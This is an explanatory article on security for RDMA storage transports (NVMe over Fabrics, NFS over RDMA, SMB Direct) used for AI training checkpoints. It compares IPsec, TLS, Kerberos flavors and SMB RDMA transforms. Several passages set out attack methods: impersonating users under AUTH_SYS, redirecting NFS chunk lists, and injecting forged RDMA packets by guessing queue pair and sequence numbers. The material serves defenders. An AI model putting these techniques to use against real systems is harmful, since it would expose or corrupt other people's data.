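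NVM Express has revised the document since then. It dates revision 1.1 to August 2024 and announced revision 1.2 in August 2025. According to AMP, the August 2026 release updated the transport specifications again. The accounts of that release by AMP and Techstrong IT mention no secure channel for RDMA, but neither discusses the RDMA transport in detail. Buyers can't tell from the 2023 text what the current revision requires, so they should ask the vendor which revision a product follows and which secure channel, if any, it implements.

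The *NVMe RDMA Transport Conformance Test Suite* (2023) from UNH-IOL, a university testing laboratory, lists a case called "Secure Channel Required but Not Established", marked "FYI". The case's title implies that an RDMA target might require a secure channel, but doesn't identify a protocol that could provide one.

### IPsec over RoCEv2

IPsec protects individual IP packets, which suits RDMA better than protecting a stream. Taranov and colleagues describe IPsec over RoCE as wrapping RoCEv2 packets in IPsec packets. If the RNIC does the encryption, it can decrypt each packet as it arrives, process it as ordinary RDMA and place the data directly in memory.

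RoCEv2 packets bypass the operating system and its IPsec software, so the RNIC has to encrypt them itself unless a separate gateway on the network does. A card that can encrypt ordinary IP traffic may not be able to encrypt RoCEv2, so an operator should test it with RDMA traffic.

IPsec's usual encryption format is called ESP, and it can cover a packet in two ways. In transport mode, the original IP header stays readable, because the network needs it to deliver the packet. ESP encrypts everything after it:

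- the UDP header
- the RDMA headers, with the queue pair number, packet sequence number and any memory key and address
- the data

In tunnel mode, ESP also encrypts the original IP header and puts a new one in front. Both modes normally include a keyed integrity check that detects changes. An on-path attacker can then see which machines or gateways are communicating and how much they send, but can't read the checkpoint or change it undetected.

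An IPsec policy selects which packets to encrypt by IP address, protocol and port. All RoCEv2 packets go to the same UDP port, so in practice one policy covers all the RDMA traffic between two addresses. The NVMe port number can't single out the storage connection either, because NVM Express specifies that the port number in the discovery record helps set up the connection but isn't part of the RDMA endpoint's address.

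Every queue pair between the two machines therefore uses the same protected link. Taranov and colleagues assume that an ordinary user on one of the machines doesn't have the IPsec keys but can send traffic over the link. The card encrypts that user's packets just as it does the storage driver's. Both arrive at the other machine from an authenticated address, which is why IPsec didn't stop the packet injection in their experiments.

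IPsec stops a hostile host if each pair of machines has its own keys. With one key for the whole cluster, an attacker with administrator rights on any node could forge packets from any other. Virtual network cards could also narrow IPsec policies by giving each user or virtual machine a separate IP address.

IPsec's formal status for NVMe is unclear. DeSanti's 2021 comparison of storage protocols listed it as "also an option" for NVMe over IP networks, but the 2023 version of the table doesn't include it. Taranov and colleagues describe secure channels using IPsec as part of the NVMe security extension. The 2023 RDMA specification doesn't support that description, though an operator can run IPsec below NVMe whether or not the specification mentions it.

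### Why InfiniBand is different

IPsec can't protect native InfiniBand packets because they aren't IP packets. The NVMe specification does require every host and subsystem using RDMA to have an IP address, including those on InfiniBand, but that address is for setting up the connection. The checkpoint then travels in native InfiniBand packets.

IPsec can protect ordinary IP traffic on an InfiniBand network, but not the native RDMA traffic on the same network.

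DeSanti expects a future form of certificate authentication, based on the device security standard SPDM, to work on all NVMe transports. This could give InfiniBand hosts a better login, but it would not by itself encrypt the data that follows. A vendor that claims to offer encryption for InfiniBand storage should be able to say whether the encryption covers one-sided reads and writes.

### Moving checkpoints to TCP

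For an operator who needs a secure channel today, the best-specified option is to move checkpoint storage from RDMA to NVMe over TCP with TLS. The GPUs can still use RDMA to exchange data with each other. An InfiniBand cluster can make the same change by running TCP over its IP layer, but its storage traffic loses the speed of native RDMA.

Switching from RDMA to TCP can be a small change on the storage side. According to SPDK's documentation, replacing "rdma" with "TCP" in the setup command creates a TCP listener for the subsystem. TLS must be configured separately. The administrator should also remove the old RDMA listener, because an attacker can use it to avoid TLS.

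Protecting the data this way uses processor time and gives up direct data placement. How much this slows a checkpoint save depends on the hardware, but some clusters, like the one Lablup measured, have unused storage bandwidth.

Some software supports TLS, but operators need to check the exact versions. SPDK's documentation and the Linux target's code both refer to TLS, but a particular Linux distribution or storage array may not support the whole procedure. According to NVM Express, revisions 1.0 and 1.1 of the NVMe/TCP specification derive the TLS key in incompatible ways, so a host and an array can both advertise TLS and still fail to connect.

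A claim that a storage product "supports TLS" is too vague to rely on. The vendor should be able to confirm that the product follows revision 1.1 or later, can require TLS and accepts a different key for each host. If the operator wants to avoid managing 100,000 PSKs, the product must also support keys generated by the login.

TLS protects only the connection on which it runs. If GPU nodes save checkpoints to a file server that reaches its drives over NVMe/TCP, TLS between the server and the drives does not protect data traveling between the GPU nodes and the server.

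### The three transports compared

The table assumes the operator has turned on two-way login and, where available, a secure channel with separate keys for each pair of machines.

| | NVMe over TCP with TLS | NVMe over RoCEv2 with IPsec | NVMe over native InfiniBand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine is connecting? | The login or a configured PSK proves it, and TLS protects the connection afterward | The login proves it, and IPsec then authenticates packets by machine, not by queue pair | The login proves it, but later packets carry no proof |
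| Which user is asking? | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |
| Has anyone altered the data? | TLS reveals alteration on the network | IPsec reveals alteration on the network, but a user on either machine may still inject packets | No keyed check |
| Can anyone else read it? | Not on the network | Not on the network | Yes, anyone on the path |

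## NFS over RDMA: security flavors and the loss of direct placement

Unlike an NVMe over Fabrics target, an NFS server can tell which user is asking for data, because every request has a field for the user's identity. The security flavor determines whether the client proves that identity or only asserts it. Kerberos provides proof and can also protect the file data, but protecting the data over RDMA means giving up direct data placement.

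### How a request is split

NFS requests are remote procedure calls (RPCs), in which the client sends a call and the server returns a reply. Over RDMA, a transport header precedes each message. RFC 8166, the standard for NFS over RDMA, defines the header as four 32-bit fields (a transaction number, the protocol version, a flow-control value and the message type) followed by lists of "chunks", which are parts of the message that travel separately.

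Small requests need no chunks. In NFS version 3, a request for a file's attributes is 56 bytes and the reply is about 100 bytes, so each fits in a single RDMA send. Every implementation must accept messages of up to 1,024 bytes this way, and some accept more.

A 1 MB piece of a checkpoint is too large to send inline, so the client takes the file data out of the call, leaves the byte count in place, and adds an entry to the header for each region of memory that holds the data. Each entry gives the region's memory key, address and length, and the position in the call where the data belongs. The server's RNIC fetches the data, and the server then processes the call as if the data had arrived in that position.

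A message may be too long even without the file data, or it may contain nothing the client is allowed to remove. The client then puts the entire call in one chunk and sends only the header. Lever and colleagues call this a Long Message.

The listed memory always belongs to the client, so someone who tampers with the chunk lists is attacking the memory of the GPU nodes.

### AUTH_SYS

With AUTH_SYS, the client sends a user ID, a group ID and up to 16 additional group IDs, which the server checks against the file's permissions. Nothing in the request proves that these IDs are correct. The request also contains a name for the client machine, but *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* (Myklebust and Lever, 2022) notes that servers typically ignore it because it doesn't have to match the machine's real name.

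This arrangement relies on the client's operating system to keep users apart. An ordinary user can't choose a number there, but an administrator can.

Suppose Alice has user ID 2001 and has made her checkpoint readable only by her. Bob has administrator rights on node 17, a compute node allowed to use the storage server.

1. Bob starts a program on node 17 under user number 2001. As an administrator, he doesn't need Alice's password.
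2. The program opens Alice's checkpoint, and the NFS client on node 17 sends the request with the number 2001.
3. The server finds that user 2001 owns the file and returns the data.

This works even if Alice has never used node 17. The server handles Bob's request as an ordinary read, and he makes it without forging a packet or exploiting a bug. He could overwrite the checkpoint in the same way.

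A user without administrator rights would have to write a program that sends its own NFS requests. Servers traditionally defend against this by accepting requests only from low-numbered network ports, which Unix systems reserve for administrators. The RPC standard warns that some systems don't enforce this restriction, and the defense wouldn't stop Bob.

AUTH_SYS doesn't authenticate the server either. In *Security for the NFSv4 Protocols*, a proposed revision of the NFSv4 security rules, Noveck (2026) warns that this lets an attacker impersonate the server. An impostor server could do the same harm to a checkpoint as a false NVMe target.

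Myklebust and Lever say AUTH_SYS remains common partly because Kerberos takes a lot of work to run at scale. Administrators have to provide keys for every client, even short-lived ones. Kerberos also typically requires one organization to manage both machine and user identities, but a cloud provider may want to manage the machines and leave user identities to its customers.

### What export controls prevent

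An NFS server "exports" a directory to a list of clients, often identified by IP address. The list blocks machines with other addresses, such as a laptop elsewhere in the building, but Bob can still get in because he is on node 17, which is listed. A hostile, unlisted host can also get in by taking over a listed address, and Noveck says attackers can easily defeat source-address checks.

A shorter list helps more. If the server exports Alice's directory only to the nodes that run her jobs, Bob first has to get administrator rights on one of those nodes or take over its address. However, someone has to update the list whenever the scheduler moves her jobs.

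Root squashing applies to user number 0, the administrator account known as root, which Unix normally allows to read any file. The server treats requests from root as if they came from an account with few rights, usually called "nobody". This prevents Bob from reading everyone's files as root. It also protects root's files on the server, which Noveck warns could give an attacker permanent access. But it changes only user number 0, so it doesn't affect Bob's request, which uses the number 2001.

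Root squashing can remove the separation between users. If training jobs run as root on the GPU nodes, the server stores all their checkpoints as owned by "nobody", and root on any other permitted node has the same access to them.

Noveck thinks excluding root is probably not enough in most environments. A server would do better to exclude several sensitive users, or to accept only one user or group. If each node in a cluster belongs to one team, the server could accept only that team's user numbers from it. This would stop Bob, provided he and Alice are on different teams and the server can identify node 17 by something better than its IP address.

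### Kerberos authentication

RPCSEC_GSS is a framework that lets RPC use an external authentication system. Every NFSv4 client and server must support it with Kerberos, but operators don't have to turn it on.

In Kerberos, a central server issues a ticket to a user who has logged in. The client uses the ticket to set up a session key with the storage server and then proves the user's identity with a keyed checksum on each request. Bob can still claim to be Alice, but without her ticket he can't compute the checksum, so the server rejects the request.

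This works only while Bob can't get Alice's ticket. If her job runs on node 17, he can take the ticket from the node and use it. Tickets also expire, so a job that runs for weeks needs a way to renew them, which may mean storing a longer-lasting key on the node. Kerberos therefore limits Bob to the files of users whose jobs run on his node. That helps a lot on a cluster with many small jobs, but only a little on one like Lablup's, where a single job often used nearly every node.

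The server must also refuse AUTH_SYS for the same directory, because NFS servers can accept several flavors at once. If AUTH_SYS is one of them, Bob can use it.

Kerberos comes in three flavors:

- **krb5** authenticates the user and the server. Its checksum covers the RPC header of each message but not the arguments or the file data.
- **krb5i** adds a keyed checksum over the arguments and results, including the file data.
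- **krb5p** encrypts the arguments and results and also reveals alteration. Parts of the RPC header stay readable.

Using krb5 stops Bob in the original example, but an on-path attacker, such as someone who controls a switch, can still copy a checkpoint as it crosses the network or change the data while leaving the header intact.

Krb5 keeps direct data placement but has two smaller drawbacks. It makes RPC headers longer, so some requests that would have fit in a single send need a slower method. Also, some clients set up the Kerberos session over a separate TCP connection, so a server that offers Kerberos over RDMA must also offer NFS over TCP. The administrator therefore can't close the TCP port, and should apply the same access rules to it as to the RDMA port.

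### Why integrity and privacy rule out separate chunks

RPC encodes each message as a continuous stream of bytes. If a piece of data isn't a multiple of four bytes long, the encoder pads it with up to three bytes. Krb5i computes its checksum after this step, so the checksum depends on the padding.

When a client sends file data in a separate chunk, it removes the padding from the message along with the data and never sends that padding to the server. Suppose the last write of a checkpoint is 1,000,001 bytes long. The encoder adds three bytes of padding, and the client computes the checksum over all 1,000,004. The server receives only 1,000,001 bytes and has to supply the other three. Padding bytes are often zeros, but they don't have to be. If the client used other values and the server fills in zeros, the checksums differ and the server rejects genuine data.

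Lever and colleagues therefore prohibit senders from moving data in separate chunks when krb5i or krb5p is on.

The padding problem explains only part of this rule. A full 1 MB write is 1,048,576 bytes, a multiple of four, so it has no padding and the checksum would match. Encryption is harder to deal with because krb5p encrypts the file data together with the other arguments. That leaves no separate item to take out, and taking the data out beforehand would leave it unencrypted. With either flavor, the receiver must also keep the data from programs until it has checked it, and both ends use intermediate buffers for this.

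With krb5i, a 1 MB checkpoint write goes like this:

1. The client copies the file data into a buffer with the rest of the call.
2. Its processor computes the checksum. With krb5p, it encrypts the contents.
3. The client registers the buffer and sends a header that lists the whole call as one chunk.
4. The server's RNIC reads the call into an intermediate buffer.
5. The server's processor checks or decrypts the call and copies the file data to where the file system needs it.

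For a read, the client sets aside a buffer for the longest possible reply, the server writes the whole protected reply into it, and the client checks the reply and copies out the data.

The two machines lose direct data placement, but the RNIC still moves the data by RDMA, so a count of RDMA traffic might not show the change. SMB Direct has had a similar fallback.

For the 14 TB checkpoint, this means about 14 million writes, with processors at both ends checking and copying every byte.

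Special hardware could in principle take over the encryption, but Myklebust and Lever reported in 2022 that none had reached the market for krb5p. They consider this approach impractical for large systems with many users because each user's messages need a different key. A training cluster might have few enough users writing checkpoints to keep the number of keys manageable, but it would still need the hardware.

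The four flavors compare as follows:

| | AUTH_SYS | krb5 | krb5i | krb5p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proves which user is asking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reveals altered file data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hides file data on the network | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps direct data placement | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### The transport header

No flavor protects the transport header, because RPCSEC_GSS works in the layer above it. Even with krb5p, an on-path attacker can read and change the transaction number, the flow-control value and the chunk lists.

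An attacker can redirect checkpoint data by changing a chunk list. Suppose a GPU node is restarting from a checkpoint over a krb5 mount and has several reads in progress. Each request's chunk list contains a buffer's address and memory key, and the key crosses the network unencrypted. If the attacker replaces the address and key in one request with those from another, the server writes the first request's data into the second request's buffer, and the first buffer keeps its old contents. During a save, the same change makes the server fetch the wrong memory and store it in the checkpoint file. Krb5 detects neither change because its checksums don't cover the transport header, which carries the chunk list.

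The attacker needs a memory key that is currently valid on that connection. Lever and colleagues recommend that clients use unpredictable keys, register memory just before a request uses it, and invalidate the key as soon as the request completes. This limits an attacker to the buffers of requests in progress, though a node may have many of those while it saves or loads a checkpoint.

With krb5i or krb5p, the client can detect that a reply contains the wrong data, but by then the RNIC may already have overwritten another buffer. Changes to the other header fields can make the client repeat requests or lose its connection, which would delay a save.

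An ordinary user on the node may be able to break the connection without interfering with the network. If a program keeps starting and aborting requests, the client may withdraw the memory before the server's replies arrive. The failed transfers can then repeatedly close the connection for everyone who shares it.

Lever and colleagues require sites that want both data protection and efficiency to use protection below the RPC layer. Their example is IPsec, which some RDMA hardware can run with little loss of efficiency and which also encrypts the transport header. Using krb5 to identify users and IPsec to protect the packets would settle all four questions about an NFS over RDMA transfer and keep direct data placement. They also refer to a method for tying the Kerberos session to the IPsec channel, which should prevent an attacker from relaying the session over a different channel.

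This combination has the same limits that IPsec has for NVMe over RDMA, so it can't protect native InfiniBand traffic, for example.

### RPC-with-TLS

Myklebust and Lever's standard, RFC 9289, adds TLS to RPC. TLS encrypts the whole connection, including the RPC headers, whichever flavor the requests use.

The client opens a connection and sends an empty call with the special flavor AUTH_TLS. If the server supports TLS, its reply contains the word "STARTTLS", and the two sides run a TLS 1.3 handshake. Unlike NVMe over TCP, RPC-with-TLS doesn't open a second connection for the handshake. Each side must discard anything that arrives before the handshake.

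The first call is unencrypted, so an on-path attacker can alter the exchange so that the server appears not to support TLS. As with NVMe, the client therefore has to require TLS, not just permit it. The client can also learn from a secure DNS record that it should expect TLS, a use of DNS that Lever (2026) is developing in *RPC TLS with DANE*.

The server must have a certificate or another unique identity, but a client may stay anonymous. If the client is anonymous, TLS gives the server no additional reason to trust an AUTH_SYS user ID. Myklebust and Lever recommend that both machines authenticate, so that the server can decide which user IDs to accept from each client.

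Even then, TLS identifies only the machine. Node 17 has a valid certificate, so Bob can still claim to be user 2001 unless the server limits the user IDs it accepts from that node. It is better to use krb5 to authenticate the user and TLS to protect the data. Krb5i and krb5p are largely redundant over TLS, and Myklebust and Lever say sites should turn them off in that case.

Certificates also avoid the key-management problem of NVMe over TCP. Every implementation of RPC-with-TLS must support them, and each machine needs only one.

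RPC-with-TLS works only over TCP and UDP. Myklebust and Lever say that security below the RDMA layer is possible, but they don't specify a mechanism. They leave the exchange of certificates to a future version of the RPC-over-RDMA protocol.

An operator who wants TLS therefore has to move checkpoints to NFS over TCP and, as with NVMe, close the RDMA port afterward.

### Proposals for securing NFS over RDMA

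Noveck's June 2026 draft would require servers, in all versions of NFSv4, to refuse AUTH_SYS requests from clients they haven't authenticated. The current version of RPC-over-RDMA has no way to authenticate machines, and the draft calls AUTH_SYS on such connections "inherently problematic". Read strictly, the new rule would end the use of AUTH_SYS over RDMA unless something else, such as IPsec, authenticated the client.

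The draft would also let a server tell clients that a directory requires an encrypted connection, or one that is encrypted and authenticates both machines. Clients currently have to find this out by trial and error.

These are proposals, and Noveck marks many passages as still needing consensus. It is still open whether the overhead of encryption justifies leaving it off. Noveck says it does not, but offers a compromise that would let heavy users of NFS go without encryption as long as hardware to handle it isn't available at a reasonable price. Checkpoint storage over RDMA could easily qualify, so the new recommendations on encryption might change little there at first.

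Noveck argues that even when a storage network is closed to outsiders, some attackers in an organization of significant size will already have legitimate access. The draft makes an exception for very restricted networks, where there is enough trust for every machine to have the same root password. A cluster that belongs to one small team might fit that description, but Alice and Bob's cluster doesn't.

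Progress on RDMA itself seems slow. Noveck says work on authenticating machines is under way as part of version 2 of RPC-over-RDMA, and that NFS also needs an RDMA transport with encryption. But the version 2 draft, *RPC-over-RDMA Version 2 Protocol* (Lever and Noveck, 2022), was last revised in June 2022, and the IETF, which publishes the NFS standards, lists it as expired. Noveck is an author of both documents, so work may be continuing privately, but an operator shouldn't rely on it.

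*Remote Procedure Call over QUIC Version 1* (Coddington, Mayhew and Lever, 2026) proposes running RPC over QUIC, a newer internet transport with built-in TLS-level security. This could eventually give NFS another encrypted transport, but it wouldn't use RDMA.

For now, operators depend on what their existing software does, which the standards don't settle. Before relying on a Linux client or server, an operator should check that the server refuses AUTH_SYS on a directory meant for Kerberos, including over RDMA. The operator should also check whether a krb5i or krb5p connection runs over RDMA or has switched to TCP, and whether a rule that requires TLS also blocks unprotected requests to the RDMA port.

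## SMB Direct: signing, encryption and the fallback to slower transfers

As with NFS, SMB's signing and encryption conflicted with direct data placement. They covered SMB messages, but RDMA moved the file data outside those messages, so turning on either protection in Windows used to stop direct placement. Windows Server 2022 and Windows 11 avoid this by protecting the data before RDMA moves it.

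### From a TCP login to an RDMA connection

A Windows client normally contacts the server over TCP first, even if both machines have RNICs. The connection then develops like this:

1. The client sends a Negotiate request, which lists the protocol versions and options it supports, and the server chooses among them. This step authenticates nobody.
2. The user logs in with Kerberos or the older NTLM protocol. Both prove the user's identity to the server, and Kerberos also proves the server's identity to the client.
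3. Both machines derive session keys from the login.
4. The client asks the server for a list of its network interfaces and looks for pairs of RNICs that can reach each other.
5. The client opens RDMA connections and attaches them to the user's existing session.

According to Microsoft's *6 Appendix A*, a set of notes on how Windows implements the SMB specification, the client by default opens two connections for each suitable pair of RNICs. It keeps the TCP connection in case RDMA fails, according to Microsoft's guide to SMB Direct. An attacker who blocks the RDMA traffic can therefore slow a checkpoint save, but the protection should remain because the TCP connection belongs to the same session.

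Setting up the RDMA connection does not authenticate either side, so the server learns the client's identity only from the login. In Microsoft's example, *4.1 Establishing a Connection*, the two sides agree on message and transfer sizes, and on how many messages each may send before it needs permission to send more.

That login identifies the user but not the machine. As with Kerberos on NFS, Bob can use the credentials of anyone whose job is running on his node. Windows Server 2025 can also check client machines' certificates, but only with SMB over QUIC, which is an alternative to RDMA.

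### Kerberos, NTLM and the session keys

A Kerberos ticket is for one server, and only that server can extract the session key from it, so a false server that receives the ticket can't complete the login.

NTLM is a challenge-and-response login based on the user's password. An attacker can relay a server's challenge to the user and the user's response back to the server, and so log in as that user. The attacker doesn't learn the session key, though, so can't sign later messages. Ned Pyle, who announced the file-sharing features of Windows Server 2022 for Microsoft, lists this kind of relay among the attacks that signing prevents. Administrators can also set clients running Windows Server 2025 or Windows 11 version 24H2 to refuse NTLM entirely.

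The current version of SMB, 3.1.1, makes the keys depend on the messages that led up to them. Microsoft's *SMB 3.1.1 Encryption in Windows 10* gives the key for data sent from server to client as

Ks = SMB3KDF(SessionKey, "SMBS2CCipherKey" || 00h, H)

where SMB3KDF is a key derivation function, SessionKey comes from the login, the text marks the direction of the traffic, and H is a hash of the Negotiate and login messages.

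If an on-path attacker deletes an option from the client's Negotiate request, the client and server hash different messages, so they get different values of H and different keys. The next signed message then fails its check, and the connection closes. Windows servers sign their last login reply unless the user is a guest or anonymous, so the client can detect the change even if neither side requires signing later. The NVMe login has no such check on the negotiated options.

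This check doesn't prevent an attacker from downgrading the connection to SMB 1.0, an obsolete version without encryption. Microsoft's *SMB security enhancements* therefore recommends disabling SMB 1.0 on the server. A false server could once also bypass the protection by accepting any user as a guest, but Windows clients have refused guest logins since Windows 10 version 1709 and Windows Server 2019.

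### What a signature covers

An SMB signature covers one whole message, including the message and session numbers in its header. A small write carries its data inside the message, so the signature covers the data too. Windows clients transfer data this way by default for reads and writes of up to 4 KB.

For a larger write, the client sends only a list of buffers, and the server's RNIC fetches the data by RDMA read, as in NFS over RDMA. A signature on the request would cover the list but not the contents of the buffers, so an on-path attacker could change the weights without invalidating the signature. Encrypting the request would leave the data unencrypted.

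SMB's buffer list is part of the signed message, so an attacker can't redirect checkpoint data by editing it, as they can with an NFS chunk list. But encrypting the request doesn't keep the memory keys secret, because they also appear in the unencrypted RDMA headers.

### The fallback in Windows Server 2016 and 2019

Older versions of Windows solved the problem by putting all the file data back inside SMB messages. Microsoft's *Reduced networking performance after you enable SMB Encryption or SMB Signing* describes this as a deliberate policy in Windows Server 2016 and 2019. When signing or encryption is on, the two machines still use the RDMA connection, but only to send and receive messages of at most 1,394 bytes. The sender splits larger SMB messages into fragments, and the receiver reassembles them.

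A 1 MB write then takes at least 753 fragments, and the 14 TB checkpoint takes about 10 billion. The NFS fallback is less drastic because the server's RNIC can still fetch a whole protected call with an RDMA read. Microsoft says the SMB fallback made RDMA as slow as TCP, and recommends that highly secure sites running these older releases not use RDMA.

The fallback doesn't weaken the protection, because the signature or encryption now covers every byte of the file. The slowdown is easy to miss because the share keeps working. Windows clients can log event 30909 when SMB Direct is used with signing and event 30910 when it is used with encryption. The text of both events includes a suggestion to turn the protection off for speed. Windows performance counters also track the bytes moved by RDMA reads and writes. If these counters stay near zero during a large copy, the data is probably traveling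 in messages.

### How RDMA transforms work

The newer design protects the data separately from the message. MS-SMB2, Microsoft's specification for the protocol, calls each kind of protection an RDMA transform. Its section *2.2.3.1.6 SMB2_RDMA_TRANSFORM_CAPABILITIES* defines two, encryption and signing.

The client lists the transforms it supports in its Negotiate request. The server keeps the ones it also supports, which may be none. A write with encryption then works as follows, according to Microsoft's *3.2.4.7 Application Requests Writing to a File or Named Pipe* and Microsoft's *3.3.5.13 Receiving an SMB2 WRITE Request*:

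1. The client registers the buffer that holds the data and encrypts its contents with the session's encryption key. This also produces an authentication tag of up to 16 bytes.
2. The client sends a write request that contains a descriptor and the list of buffers. The descriptor gives the type of transform, the tag and a nonce, which is a value used in the encryption that the client must not reuse in that session.
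3. The server's RNIC fetches the encrypted data by RDMA read and puts it in a newly allocated buffer.
4. The server decrypts the data, using the tag to check it. If the check fails, the server rejects the write. Otherwise it passes the data to the file system.

With the signing transform, the client leaves the data unencrypted and puts a signature instead of the tag in the descriptor. The server recomputes the signature from the data it fetched and compares the two.

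During a restart, data moves from the server to the client. In Microsoft's *Receiving an SMB2 READ Request*, the server encrypts or signs the data, sends it by RDMA to the client's buffer, and returns the descriptor in its response. The client needs the descriptor before it can check the data in the buffer.

The request's own encryption or signature covers the descriptor. The server rejects an encryption descriptor if the request wasn't encrypted, and a signing descriptor if the request wasn't signed. An attacker therefore can't alter the data and attach a new descriptor to match.

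The descriptor also ties the data to one request. If an attacker replaces a 1 MB piece of a checkpoint with another genuine encrypted piece from the same save, the server rejects it because it doesn't match the tag in the request. The same check catches an attacker who replays data from an earlier save on the network.

The processors at both ends still have to handle every byte. On a write, the data also stops in an intermediate buffer on the server, so the term "direct data placement" is not quite accurate. The improvement over the old fallback is that the RNIC can again move large pieces by RDMA read and write. NFS has no equivalent for krb5i or krb5p.

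### Which release has what

SMB encryption includes an integrity check, so SMB doesn't add a signature when it encrypts. The server rejects a write whose descriptor specifies both the encryption and signing transforms.

SMB encryption has existed since Windows Server 2012, and signing is older. Microsoft's sources give different dates for when encryption began to work with direct data placement. In *Securing SMB3 over RDMA*, Xin (2020) told storage developers that encryption with direct placement had already shipped in 20H1, a 2020 release of Windows, and that the signing version was "feature complete". According to the notes in Microsoft's specification, however, both RDMA transforms (encryption and signing) start with Windows 11 and Windows Server 2022, and no version of Windows 10 or server release up to 20H2 uses them.

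*SMB3 Landscape and Directions* (Tran and Xin, 2021) includes a performance chart that labels the faster encrypted case "20H1" and the corresponding signed case "Windows Server 2022". 20H1, the 2020 release, may have contained an early version of encryption that differed from the final protocol, but that is a guess. An operator shouldn't count on either transform in anything older than Windows Server 2022 or Windows 11.

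| | Signing | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals altered data | Yes | Yes |
| Hides data on the network | No | Yes |
| Effect on SMB Direct in Server 2016 and 2019 | Stops direct data placement | Stops direct data placement |
| First release with an RDMA transform, per the specification | Server 2022 and Windows 11 | Server 2022 and Windows 11 |
| Default for outgoing connections in Server 2025 and Windows 11 24H2 | Required | Probably optional |

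### Defaults in Windows Server 2025 and Windows 11

Microsoft's *SMB features in Windows and Windows Server* states that Windows Server 2025 and Windows 11 version 24H2 require signing on all outgoing SMB connections. Earlier versions required it only for two special shares on domain controllers, the servers that manage logins for a Windows network.

The new rule applies to a machine acting as a client. According to the specification's notes, Windows servers by default require signing only if they are domain controllers. Two machines sign if either requires it, so a Server 2025 client signs whatever it sends to a file server. A Server 2022 client connecting to a Server 2025 file server may still send everything unsigned.

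Required signing can bring back the old fallback. If an operator upgrades a client to Server 2025 but leaves the file server on Server 2019, the client requires signing but the file server doesn't support the signing transform. The data should then return to 1,394-byte messages, and checkpoint saves could slow down sharply even though nobody has changed a security setting.

If both machines run Server 2022 or later, signing should not prevent direct data placement, but the documentation is inconsistent. MS-SMB2 describes the signing transform in detail, and the notes list the transform as supported. But its client rules for writes, and for reads in Microsoft's *3.2.4.6 Application Requests Reading from a File or Named Pipe*, allow separate RDMA transfers only if the session neither requires signing nor uses encryption.

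Read literally, this condition would rule out encryption with direct placement, which Microsoft says has worked since Server 2022, so the condition is probably left over from the older design. The evidence that signing also works with direct placement is weaker, because Microsoft's announcement and its guide to SMB Direct mention only encryption. An operator can test this on a particular pair of machines by requiring signing, copying a large file and watching the counters for RDMA reads and writes.

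Microsoft's documentation is also contradictory about encryption. Its list of SMB features describes encryption as required by default for outgoing connections in Server 2025 and Windows 11 24H2. The same entry then describes it as something administrators can require, and Microsoft's security guide explains how to turn it on. It is safer to assume that encryption is off until someone checks. Without encryption, the default settings would reveal a change to a checkpoint but wouldn't stop an on-path attacker from copying it.

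Administrators can require encryption for one share, for a whole server or on the client. Clients that don't support encryption can't connect to a share that requires it, unless the administrator allows unencrypted access. If the file server is a cluster, Windows Server 2022 and later have separate settings for signing or encrypting traffic between its machines, so encrypting a share doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint stays encrypted as it moves between them.

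### Linux and Samba

Large training clusters mostly run Linux, so the Windows design helps them only if their SMB software also supports it. The Linux kernel includes an SMB client and an SMB server called ksmbd. Samba, the older SMB server for Linux, is a separate program.

In November 2022, neither the Linux client nor ksmbd appears to have supported the transforms. A reviewer of *[PATCH] cifs*, a proposed fix for encrypted reads over RDMA, pointed out that the client typically checked that signing was off before it set up a separate RDMA transfer. With signing on, the client would keep the data inside the message, as older versions of Windows do. The reviewer wasn't sure whether the check also covered encryption.

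ksmbd had a more serious gap. According to a reply in the same discussion, *Re: [PATCH] cifs*, it encrypted the SMB response but not the data it moved by RDMA. An administrator could have turned on encryption for a checkpoint share and still had the weights cross the network in readable form. The reply agreed that ksmbd needed RDMA transforms to fix this.

The reviewer hoped that a Windows server would refuse an encrypted request that asked for an unprotected RDMA transfer. The errors that MS-SMB2 lists for write requests don't include this case, so an operator can't assume that Windows would reject it.

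The Linux kernel's *smb2pdu.h*, a source file for the client, defines the structures that carry the transforms, but this doesn't show that any code uses them. The 2022 discussion also doesn't settle what the client and ksmbd do in 2026, or whether Samba supports the transforms.

An operator who wants to use SMB Direct on Linux should therefore test the exact versions involved. One test is to save a file with recognizable content over an encrypted connection and look for that content in a capture of the RDMA traffic. If the content is readable, the encryption covers the messages but not the checkpoint. If it isn't, the operator should still check whether the data moved by RDMA read and write, because the software may have fallen back to sending it in encrypted messages.

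## Attacks that a successful login does not stop

Because an RNIC can't check who sent a packet, an attacker can insert packets into a connection that another machine has authenticated, without logging in. In *NeVerMore*, Taranov and colleagues built tools that do this and tested them on SPDK and the Linux kernel, the two most popular implementations of NVMe over Fabrics. An attacker can also bypass the login by exploiting bugs in the storage server. In 2026, a researcher found two such bugs that had been in the Linux RDMA target for about eight years.

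### Two attackers, and which end they are on

In *NeVerMore*, the user on the same node and the hostile host cannot log in or eavesdrop, so both must guess the numbers that identify the connection.

A user's packets carry the address of the machine that sends them. A user on a GPU node can therefore forge the node's messages to the storage server, but forging the server's messages to the node requires an account on the server. Taranov and colleagues treat both cases as one attacker, but they differ greatly on a training cluster, where ordinary users run jobs on the GPU nodes and usually have no account on the storage servers. A hostile host can impersonate either the node or the server.

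### Why the RNIC accepts a forged packet

On a TCP network, the operating system stops ordinary users from composing packets for someone else's connection. With RDMA, any program can create a queue pair on the network card and choose which remote queue pair it sends to, without first contacting the remote machine. Taranov and colleagues tested cards from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) and Broadcom, and none of the cards checked whether another local queue pair already had the same destination.

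RDMA packets contain the destination queue pair's number but not the source's. If the attacker's queue pair has the same destination as the storage driver's, the server can't tell their packets apart. Its RNIC passes both to the NVMe target as messages from the host that logged in.

The attacker still has to guess two numbers, one of which is the destination's queue pair number. All five card models assigned queue pair numbers in sequence and restarted from a fixed point after a reboot. Storage connections usually open at boot, so their queue pair numbers are easy to predict.

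The other is the packet sequence number, which starts at a random value. It has 2^24 possible values, about 16.8 million, and a wrong guess doesn't disturb the connection, so the attacker can try them all. This took 1.6 seconds on a 25 Gb/s card with many queue pairs, and would take about 124 seconds with one at a time. Limiting queue pairs per user would slow the search, but two minutes is still short compared with a training run. Trying every value also returns the counter to where it started, so the real host may not detect anything.

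A hostile host must first take over the real machine's network address. On RoCEv2, an administrator can just assign it. InfiniBand addresses come from a central subnet manager, and people generally believed nothing else could set them. But Taranov and colleagues found that an administrator could change a card's address for several seconds before the subnet manager restored it. On their cluster, that was always long enough to begin the attack.

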